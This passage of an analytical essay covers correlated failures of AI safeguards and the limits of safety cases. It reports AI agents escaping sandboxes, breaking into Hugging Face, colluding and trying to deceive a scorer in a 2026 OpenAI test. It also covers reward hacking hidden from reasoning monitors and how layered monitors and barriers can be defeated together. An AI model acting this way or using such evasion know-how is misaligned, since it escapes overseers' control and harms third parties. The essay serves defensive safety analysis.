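So far the harm has fallen on one user with one panel. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan described a wider version called algorithmic monoculture, in which many organizations make decisions with the same algorithm, or with algorithms that behave alike, and so all make the same error. Spiro compares it to planting one variety of a crop, which may give the best harvest in most years but fail if a disease arrives that it can't resist. Banks that use the same risk model have a similar problem.

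Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms with the same vacancy, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen AI model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of these people were presumably unsuitable, and 20 careful human recruiters would also have agreed about many of them. But applying to 20 firms gives an applicant whom the models misjudge far fewer than 20 separate chances.

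The same reasoning applies to safety checks. If most AI companies test their models with a handful of similar AI judges, a dangerous behavior that those judges miss could go undetected at all of those companies. There would be no disagreement among the judges that might prompt a closer look.

People may not be a fully separate check either, if they adopt the opinions of the AI systems they consult. Spiro tested whether the predictions of forecasters on the website Metaculus moved towards the models' after ChatGPT appeared, and found no clear sign that they had. However, the test had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of the size that Spiro estimated. These forecasters are also skilled and comfortably beat the models, so they may be less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

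### From exam questions to safety monitors

These results apply only partly to the classifiers and monitors around a model such as GPT-6 Astra. The measure that Kim and colleagues used doesn't apply at all, because a monitor's verdict is either safe or unsafe, so two monitors that both miss a harmful answer have necessarily made the same mistake. A 60% agreement rate on wrong exam answers doesn't show how often two monitors miss the same harmful answer, which is what matters here.

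Joint failures might also be rarer in monitoring than on exams, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Developers can train a classifier specifically for monitoring and set it to flag anything even slightly suspicious, whereas a model taking an exam has to commit to one answer.

Other differences make the exam figures look optimistic. Exam questions aren't designed to be hard, but an attacker will search for inputs that the safeguards get wrong. When two programs in a triple share the circle mistake, the triple fails on about 4 in 10,000 random inputs. Someone who knows about the mistake can choose one of the 419 bad inputs every time, so the triple always fails. For safeguards against misuse, the average failure rate on ordinary inputs is therefore much less informative than the size of the worst shared weakness and how easily an attacker can find it.

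Two studies measured safeguards directly. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that seven layered safeguards did not fail independently, and that the difficulty of the cases explained much of the overlap in their failures. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that better code monitors agreed with each other more, and that combining monitors from different model lineages brought no detectable gain.

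These findings fit the exam results fairly well. They also suggest that a developer who builds a panel from the monitors that agree least could end up with the worst ones, because weak monitors may disagree when each is wrong in different places, and two good monitors will often agree because both are right.

Monitors can also fail together because they read the same input. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) asked eight AI services to find and repair errors in records. In one condition, all eight got the same faulty version of a record. In the other, each got a version drawn at random from the same pool. The average failure rate was nearly the same, at 59.9% and 59.2%, but all eight failed on 117 of the 1,677 records when they shared a version, compared with 77 when each got a random version. The result is only suggestive, because it missed the standard Zinner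 had set in advance for confirming it, but it illustrates how a shared input could add joint failures that wouldn't be noticeable in the average failure rate.

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found a much stronger effect of this kind. When monitors read the same misleading record, they wrongly approved actions together, whichever model they ran on, including current frontier models.

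The remedy is a version of the signal diversity used in reactor protection systems. For an AI agent that pays invoices, one monitor could check each payment against the invoice, and another could check it against the company's own list of suppliers' bank accounts. A forged invoice would then fool only the first monitor, even if both ran on the same model. This works only if the two records are separate, and it would fail if the forger had also changed the list.

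## When the AI system or its training is the shared cause

A shared cause can be passive or adaptive. A passive cause, such as a flood, damages whatever is in its way. The water at Fukushima Daiichi filled the low areas, and if TEPCO had moved the switchgear upstairs, the water would not have reached it. An adaptive cause, such as a forger, decides what to attack next after seeing what has worked so far. If a company starts checking invoices against its list of suppliers, a forger who learns of the check will try to change the list too.

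An error in training can weaken several layers of AI safeguards at once, because those layers rely on how the model behaves or what it writes. This is a passive cause that pumps and generators do not face. AI safeguards also face an adaptive cause if a capable model, or a person misusing one, works through the layers until all of them have failed.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers train models partly by scoring their work, and models often learn to take shortcuts that get a high score without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share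 of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more of Google's figures. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run. If that means 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that caught only the mentioned shortcuts would have recorded a 10% improvement while the real problem grew by a quarter. (This is rough, because features that suggest a shortcut don't prove that the model took one.)

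The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although it comes from only two runs.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists training, checks while the model runs, monitoring after launch and "AI control" as separate measures. A mistake in training can weaken any of the others that read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's published accounts show how many layers that can be. At OpenAI, people or programs read a model's reasoning in order to:

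- interrupt a task that is going wrong;
- look for cheating during training;
- score the alignment tests that inform a release;
- alert security staff at any hour;
- find out afterwards what happened in an incident.

A penalty like Google's could weaken all five and also make the results look better, since the monitors would raise fewer alarms and test scores would improve. Sandboxes (isolated computers where a model's code runs), network limits and identity checks would be unaffected, because they don't depend on what the model writes.

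Like Google, Anthropic has exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure. The blog thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists this among the problems that the company disclosed in August. A customer who uses one company's model to monitor the other's could therefore have two models with the same training fault. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

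### Defeating barriers one at a time

Suppose three barriers stand between an AI agent and the internet, and each attempt on a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A passive hazard that must get past all three at once will succeed once in a billion attempts. But an agent that keeps its position after each success needs only about 1,000 attempts per barrier, or 3,000 in all. Similarly, a lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 30 tries.

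The barriers in this example are still statistically independent, but multiplying their failure probabilities gives the wrong answer because the agent can defeat them one at a time. If a thousand agents share what they learn, each needs to make only three attempts for the group to make 3,000.

The defender's best hope is to notice the failed attempts. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads somebody to stop the agent. The agent then gets past one barrier with probability

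s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

With s at 0.001 and d at 0.01, this is about 0.09, and the chance of getting past all three barriers is about 1 in 1,300. If nobody reacts to failed attempts, d is zero and the agent will succeed eventually.

This is a further reason to distrust failure rates from ordinary use. A company could record no joint failures in a billion requests and still have safeguards that a few thousand deliberate attempts would defeat. Those attempts could come from human attackers or from a model. But a misaligned model starts inside the system, and some of the safeguards, such as its refusals and its readable reasoning, are part of its own behavior.

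### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it did not plan to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), when agents got stuck, they left their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

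Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and obtained some of its internal data. The break-in did not affect OpenAI customer data.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that within four hours the agents had a method of cheating on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept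 the cheated answers, which gained them nothing because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to pass. METR says that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week.

A safety test with solvable tasks and normal reasoning limits would have given little warning, because it would mostly have covered conditions in which little went wrong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents were also more likely to join in when they had more room to reason, and OpenAI had given some of them far more than its customers get.

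The number of agents mattered too, just as adding guards can raise the risk that one is corrupt. If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, there is a 70% chance that at least one will. Some agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part, but their refusals did not stop the others.

### Which barriers gave way

| Barrier | What happened |
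|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Gave way |
| Limits on internet access | Gave way |
| Separation of agents from one another | Gave way |
| Access controls in OpenAI's research network | Gave way |
| Training to stay within the assigned task | Failed in many agents, though some refused |
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking | OpenAI had turned them off for the test |
| Customer-product instructions and a second model that reviews risky actions | OpenAI did not use them in the test |
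| Monitor that reads the agents' reasoning | Did not cover these tests |
| Security alerts and the staff who respond | Staff let the test continue in June, interrupted it in early July and stopped it after an alert on July 19 |

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers, because they would have blocked the behavior it wanted to measure. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only raises an alarm. OpenAI had no such monitor in place because it had focused its monitoring on other work, mainly its staff's use of coding agents.

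The barriers in place had a coupling factor, an internal service that supplied software packages to all the sandboxes. Both the separation between agents and the limits on internet access depended on it.

OpenAI doesn't say whether its safeguards shared an assumption, but its technical report explains that it balanced security against usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. It now advises organizations to stop assuming that sophisticated hacking needs constant human direction. Much of the arrangement makes sense if each agent works alone on its own task and can't find new flaws in the equipment around it. The sandboxes would then be strong enough, a shared service would be harmless, and a monitor could wait. That assumption was a poor one for this test in particular, because OpenAI was trying to find out how well the models could hack. TEPCO had similarly used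 one flood estimate for both its pumps and its flood precautions, although a flood can't search for weaknesses as the models could.

The people responding to alerts also seem to have shared the assumption. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared service improperly, and they advised that nobody needed to stop it. In early July, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests on July 7, but the leaders of the response had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. Unlike waves hitting a repaired sea wall, the agents looked for another route, and by July 8 they had a new message board and were back on the internet.

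Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The safeguards against hacking were off, as is usual in such tests. The models did not have to look for a way out, so the misconfiguration was a passive cause. It still weakened two barriers. The models were no longer isolated from the internet, and they had less reason to hold back because they had been told their targets were simulated.

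Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that contained the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

### Misalignment or poor security?

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two views of the Hugging Face incident. Many AI safety researchers see it mainly as a failure of alignment. They expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly, and incidents to become more common and more damaging. Many cybersecurity practitioners see a company that neglected basic precautions.

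On the alignment reading, the system itself is the common cause. The sandboxes, the network limits and Hugging Face's defenses failed in the same week because agents with the same aim attacked each of them. Nearly all of these agents were copies of one or two models, so any bad habit from training was present in hundreds of them. OpenAI's investigation supports this. It found that cheating and probing of the surrounding equipment had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behavior. The early deception and collusion that Dung and Mai describe are more worrying versions of the same problem, in which the system also works against the people checking it.

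Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position, closer to the security camp. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the incident, and that companies will probably do more good by spending an extra dollar on control than on alignment. But they consider control an unsolved problem, for which 30-year-old security practice is not enough. They think control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in better methods, turn existing research into usable tools and make sure staff use them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

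The missing barriers are good evidence for their view. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to break into outside equipment fell more than a hundredfold. In early experiments, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results somewhat overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors in its investigation. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had let the test continue after the June alert.

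The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because in Rausand and Lundteigen's terms the alignment camp describes the root cause and the security camp describes the coupling factors. Better training would make agents less likely to attack anything, while separate services and wider monitoring would make it harder for one group of agents to get through every safeguard. Removing the coupling factors may be enough for a passive cause such as a flood, but an adaptive cause can defeat one barrier and then move on to the next, even if the two have nothing in common. So the security reading is convincing about July 2026, but it becomes less reassuring as agents get better at finding new flaws.

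Kapoor and Narayanan reply partly with what they call the continuity hypothesis. They argue that agents misbehaved publicly while they were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm, which gave society time to react. That is true of this incident, and the reaction was strong. But the warning was easy to recognize partly because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the scorer. If a training error like Google's had taught them to leave out these details, the monitor might have missed the attack, and investigators would have had much less evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

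OpenAI's remedies draw on both readings. It is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. It is also adding a second, separate layer of network limits. It now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models as capable as Sol use tools, and it expects staff to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

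OpenAI also argues that with several independent controls, a group of agents must "simultaneously circumvent the full suite". That is too optimistic if the agents can keep what they gain from each success. The 30-minute rule may matter more than an extra barrier because it raises the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack. But the rule relies heavily on monitors that read the agents' reasoning. The new network limits are valuable partly because they would still work if that reasoning stopped being informative.

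### Limited capability as a safeguard

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of such risks on eight claims about misalignment. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Later claims are that severe, unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that existing safeguards would probably stop some kinds of catastrophic harm. For that severe kind of misalignment, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work.

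In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They did not think Anthropic's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

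Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the company's monitoring themselves. Still, examples missing from the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

Anthropic's claims look like layers, but several of them depend on the first. An alignment test reveals more about a model that can't recognize a test, and a monitor is more useful if the model can't hide what it is doing. A sandbox is safer around a model that can't find new flaws in it. If capability grows, all three can get worse together, as in this invented example:

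| | Limited model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss the misalignment | 10% | 50% |
| Monitor misses the harmful action | 5% | 30% |
| Sandbox gives way | 1% | 20% |
| All three fail, if independent | 0.005% | 3% |

No single safeguard becomes more than 20 times worse, but a joint failure becomes 600 times more likely, even though the failures are independent for each model.

Uncertainty about a model's capability also makes joint failure easy to underestimate. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that its model is the more capable one. The average failure rates are then 14%, 7.5% and 2.9%. Multiplying them gives about 0.03%, but the real chance of a joint failure is 0.3%, ten times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is more capable than it seems. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for software works the same way, with difficult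 inputs in place of a capable model. Anthropic lists two such possibilities among its report's limitations: its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and capabilities may change suddenly as models get larger.

Defenders also benefit from better models. OpenAI is using its own models to search for holes in its sandboxes and networks, and Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace. If sandboxes and monitors improve as fast as the models, the figures in the right-hand column need not get worse. But models' limited capability is itself a safeguard, and developers are working to remove it, so the other safeguards will have to improve just to keep the total risk the same.

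A developer that relies on its models' limited capability also needs to know when they are no longer limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concerns the risk that AI systems speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

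## What can be claimed for safeguards that may fail together

Once an AI model can cause serious harm, its developer's safety case has to rest on other safeguards instead of the model's lack of capability. The developer will probably know how often each safeguard fails in tests, but is much less likely to know how often they fail together.

### What separate failure rates guarantee

If safeguard A fails with probability pA and safeguard B with probability pB, the probability that both fail must lie between two limits:

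max(0, pA + pB − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(pA, pB)

The upper limit holds because two safeguards cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. The lower limit is above zero only for safeguards so poor that their miss rates add up to more than 100%. If A misses 70% of dangerous cases and B misses 50%, their misses must overlap in at least 20% of cases.

Suppose safeguard A misses 1 case in 100 and safeguard B misses 1 in 50. The rate at which both miss the same case could be anything from zero to 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 5,000, which is possible but no better supported than any other figure in that range. Without evidence about how the failures depend on each other, the developer can claim only 1 in 100 in the safety case, the same as for A alone, even though B may catch many of the cases A misses. Adding more safeguards would not improve the claim either,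 unless one of them missed fewer cases than A.

The upper limit means that adding B can't raise the chance of harm, provided that either safeguard can stop the harm alone and that having B doesn't make people careless about A. A majority vote, however, can be less reliable than a single program. If three programs each fail with probability p, the vote can fail with probability up to 1.5p, because two wrong programs are enough to produce a wrong verdict.

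### Testing for joint failures

If a developer runs n trials and never sees both safeguards fail together, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only joint failure rates above about 3/n. This is because, at a true joint failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no joint failures in n trials is about e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. To claim a rate below one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a joint failure.

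Each trial also has to be a case in which the safeguards were needed, and the mix of cases has to match real use. If an AI service gets 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, it will receive three million dangerous ones in about eight years. The developer will have replaced its model many times by then, and evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. Somebody would also have to find the joint misses, which raised no alarm.

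A developer could generate three million dangerous requests in much less time, but nobody would know how well they matched real ones. This is one of the reasons Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, for saying that typical AI benchmarks are not statistically valid testing.

Testing is even less help for extremely reliable systems. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. An engineer who tested them for 100 years would still have a better than 90% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might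 well conclude that the versions were independent.

Rearranging the formula for the probability that a set of voting programs fails doesn't avoid this problem, because the formula still contains the probability that two of the programs fail together. If the system must fail less than once in a billion hours, that joint probability has to be at least as small, and measuring it directly takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli also considered building a general model of joint errors from experiments. To check such a model at these failure rates, researchers would need many sets of programs and more than 100,000 years of testing for each. Experiments can show that the assumption of independence is badly wrong, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't confirm it for an extremely reliable system.

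Engineers of conventional software can make up part of the shortfall by understanding the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for n hours without failing has, with no other information, about an even chance of running for another n. If analysis has already made its engineers 95% confident that it contains no faults, they say the same n hours support a prediction of about 10n more. AI developers can't yet analyse a large model well enough to justify the longer prediction.

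### AI safeguards fail often enough to measure

Current AI safeguards fail so often that a few hundred cases can reveal a good deal about their joint failures, which makes these failures easier to study than those of flight computers.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a company's database, before the agent carries them out. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and four others were AI models acting as judges. One judge missed 59 of 560 actions that should have been blocked. Adding a second judge with the same miss rate left 29 that both missed, compared with about 6 if their misses had been independent. Adding the fixed rules instead left only 7, close to the 8 expected under independence, although the rules alone missed more actions than the second judge did.

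With only 7 joint misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%, so a cautious safety case would claim 2.6%. That is still about a quarter of the judge's own miss rate. The developer can claim this reduction because it measured the joint rate, so the safety case doesn't need the rules and the judges to be independent. Yang did not establish that they were. Three of the four pairings had too little data for the planned test to succeed, and the test did not show independence for the fourth either.

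Testing safeguards separately can also misdirect effort. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses by 20%, but it caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. A crude blocklist missed 86% of dangerous actions but caught a few that three judges had let through.

Two practical problems in the study would affect a real safety case. First, one judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer. The judge missed 1.4% of the actions if those referrals count as caught, and 9.8% if they don't. Which figure is right depends on whether a reviewer is available and reviews them properly. Second, in 50 of 112 batches, the provider used a different version of one model from the one Yang had requested. A developer could therefore measure one pair of safeguards carefully and then run a different pair.

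The study did not include an attacker who adapts to the safeguards. Someone who knows the fixed rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judges to stop it.

### A simple backup that may be perfect

Engineers can sometimes multiply two small probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from work on Sizewell B, a British reactor with two protection systems. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it had no faults, so its target was at most 1 failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system was so simple that it might have no design faults.

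Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a simple channel "possibly perfect". Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand. Let q be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If either channel can make the system safe, then

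P(both fail) ≤ pA × q

The proof starts from the fact that both channels can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. If we cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does, the probability of a joint failure is the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. A difficult demand makes A more likely to fail, but it can't change whether B contains a fault, because that is a property of the whole program. The difficulty function, which explains why two ordinary programs fail together, therefore drops out of the calculation.

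In practice nobody knows pA or q exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. If A fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and then B looks less trustworthy too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one number, C, and assume that the system certainly fails if any of them is justified:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × q

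They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for q. The total is about 2 in 100,000. If the engineers made A ten times as reliable and cut the chance that B is imperfect from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, pA times q would shrink by a factor of a thousand, but the total would only halve, because C would stay the same. C has the same role as the beta factor in calculations for generators. British nuclear assessors recommend never claiming a probability of common-cause failure below 1 in 100,000, however good the evidence looks.

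Another approach is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that q is too. Multiplying the claims gives a joint failure rate below 1 in 100 million. Adding the doubts, 5% and 10%, gives at most a 15% chance that this joint claim is wrong, even if the two doubts are linked.

The method requires B to be simple enough for engineers to prove or examine thoroughly, and the two channels must share very little equipment. "Perfect" has to mean that B never fails to prevent the harm, not just that it matches a written specification. If a test reveals even one failure in B, engineers can no longer claim that it is perfect and have to replace it.

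A sound monitor can be useless if it depends on the system it monitors. In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel-control computers and used whichever one it rated healthier, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and could warn the crew, but the warning system blocked its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. The same faulty health rating had therefore disabled both the pumps and the alarm. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

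### Guards for AI systems

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this thinking to AI. They want developers to trust AI components as little as possible and to surround them with simpler ones, ending in a guard that contains no AI. For example, an AI system might fly a drone while an ordinary navigation system checks that the drone stays inside a permitted area and takes over if it doesn't, whatever caused the AI's error.

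A simple safeguard can be crude. Emergency braking may stop a self-driving car for a cardboard box, and passengers won't tolerate frequent stops like that. So Bloomfield and Rushby put a second, different AI system between the main one and the brakes to handle most problems more gently. Nobody has to prove that the two AI systems fail independently, because the safety claim rests on the brakes. The second AI only has to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to accept.

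This works best where a program can check the danger without AI. A payment system can refuse any transfer above a limit, and a proof checker can verify a proof whoever or whatever wrote it. But no simple program can tell whether a page of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. Judging the page takes something that understands chemistry, which in practice means an expert or another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby are also wary of guardrails inside the model itself. Those rely on the model's own reading of the situation, so it is difficult to argue that they are either independent or diverse. (Some of the pair's scepticism about what language models can do has dated, but this argument doesn't depend on it.)

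A possibly perfect guard also helps when the cause is adaptive. An attacker can search for inputs that defeat channel A until pA is close to 1, which makes the bound roughly C + q. If q is 1 in 100, then leaving C aside, there is a 99% chance that no attack on the guard will ever work and a 1% chance that a persistent attacker will get through. That is a weak guarantee against a catastrophe, but more than anyone can offer for a set of AI monitors under the same attack. The sandboxes in the Hugging Face incident were also conventional software, but they were far too complicated for anyone to claim they were perfect, and the agents escaped.

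### Do generic safeguards need a list after all?

Developers use generic safeguards because they can't list every hazard. But to claim that two of these safeguards won't fail together, it seems somebody has to list everything that could defeat both. The claim has no basis if nobody can make that list, and if somebody can, the developer could have built a specific safeguard against each item on it.

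Defenders of generic safeguards can reply that coupling factors are fewer than causes of failure and easier to inspect. Two machines can be connected in only so many ways, and most of those are visible on a drawing, in a contract or on a staff rota. An inspector who finds every generator in one basement can tell that they might fail together without knowing what might flood the basement.

This is a good answer for most equipment, but inspectors learned what to look for largely from accidents and can still overlook a new kind of link. They also have to judge which shared features matter. They can avoid some of that judgment by assuming that a shared feature fails everywhere and checking which safeguards would still work, as the NRC has done with reactor software since 1993.

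For AI, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists six things that two safeguards may share, and suggests how to test for each:

| Possible link | How one might check it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Ask developers how far their data overlap, or plant marked text in public sources and see which models pick it up |
| Model lineage | Compare the models' mistakes |
| Training methods and vendor | Compare models across vendors, and hide from an AI judge who wrote each answer |
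| Tools, prompts and reference documents | Read the configuration |
| Method of checking | Note which faults each non-AI tool covers |
| Standard that the check applies | Have the owner of the requirements review them |

Engineers can inspect the tools and prompts much as they would inspect a wiring diagram, and they can usually find out which base model a safeguard uses. But even if two developers published all their training data, engineers could infer little from the percentage of overlapping text about which mistakes the models shared. Both models might have learned the same falsehood from the few pages in both datasets, or both might lack a fact that neither dataset contained.

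So an inspector has to look for the effects of shared data in the models' behavior, which again requires a list of hazards, because a test covers only those that somebody thought to include. The reply about coupling factors therefore works for the hosts, accounts and tools around an AI model, but largely fails for what the model has learned.

Ghanem suggests a measurement that partly avoids the problem when one AI writes code and another reviews it. It compares how often the reviewer misses flaws the writer introduced with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted. If the reviewer misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the two AIs probably share a blind spot. The method doesn't require predicting the writer's flaws, but someone must still find them by other means, and the planted flaws must be about equally hard to spot.

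A developer can also treat all its AI-based safeguards as one. Suppose three AI layers miss 10%, 8% and 5% of dangerous actions, and a fixed limit on what the agent can do misses 10%. Multiplying all four rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.004%. If the developer counts only the best AI layer and multiplies its rate by the fixed limit's, the result is 0.5%, or 125 times higher. The developer still needs evidence that the fixed limit and the AI layers fail independently, but that is a single claim about two very different kinds of safeguard, and the developer can inspect much of what might make them fail together.

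### Which remedy removes which link

| Remedy | What it separates | What may still be shared |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different developers | Weights and company-specific training | Public text, difficult cases, written rules |
| Non-AI safeguards | The method of judging | The specification and the record that both read |
| Separate teams | Individual slips and habits | Education, and any AI tools that both teams use |
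| Separate hosts | Outages and bad updates | Everything the models have learned |

Switching to models from different developers is probably the easiest of these, but the evidence that it helps is modest. Yang found no clear benefit from pairing judges made by different companies once the records showed which model had answered. This fits the earlier measurements of overlap between models.

Non-AI safeguards remove the link through training data, so nobody has to measure it, but their coverage is limited. Yang's rule set missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of cases about cloud services, which the rules were not written for. Even a mathematical proof that a program is correct depends on its specification and on assumptions about the hardware. Ghanem wants people to remain responsible for deciding what a system ought to do, because no tool that checks code against a specification can detect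 that the specification is wrong.

People lose their independence easily, though. A reviewer who reads the AI's verdict first may adopt it. Ghanem cites a study in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's verdict takes little effort and makes that judgment somewhat less dependent on the AI.

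Separate hosts and teams are worth having for the failures they address, but they do nothing about a dangerous request that every model misreads.

Deliberate fault injection can expose an unnoticed link between safeguards, though it doesn't separate them. Engineers can corrupt a document that two monitors both read, plant a flaw in some code, or take over an account that several safeguards trust, and then see how many safeguards fail. The final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, showed the method's limits. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real software, and the competing AI systems found 54 of them (86%). The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, but there is no way to calculate what percentage of the real flaws that was, because the total is unknown.

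Of all these measures, measuring joint misses does the most to strengthen a safety case, although it doesn't separate the safeguards either. A developer that already tests each safeguard on the same set of dangerous cases has nearly all the data it needs. It only has to keep the results for each case, instead of reporting one average for each safeguard, and count the cases that every safeguard missed.

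### What AI rules ask for

Existing rules deal more with whether people are independent than with whether failures are. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, calls for verifiers who are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. These conditions made more sense when all the verifiers were human. Ghanem points out that two organisations can satisfy all three and still use the same AI model, with the same blind spots.

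The European Union's 2024 AI law puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. In Bloomfield and Rushby's summary, they must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, test against attacks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure and report on energy use. The list does not include showing that safeguards fail separately, though a regulator could reasonably ask about that as part of assessing risk. For high-risk AI systems, the law also requires effective human oversight, and the people responsible must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the AI. The law does therefore recognise one coupling factor, the one between a machine and the person checking it.

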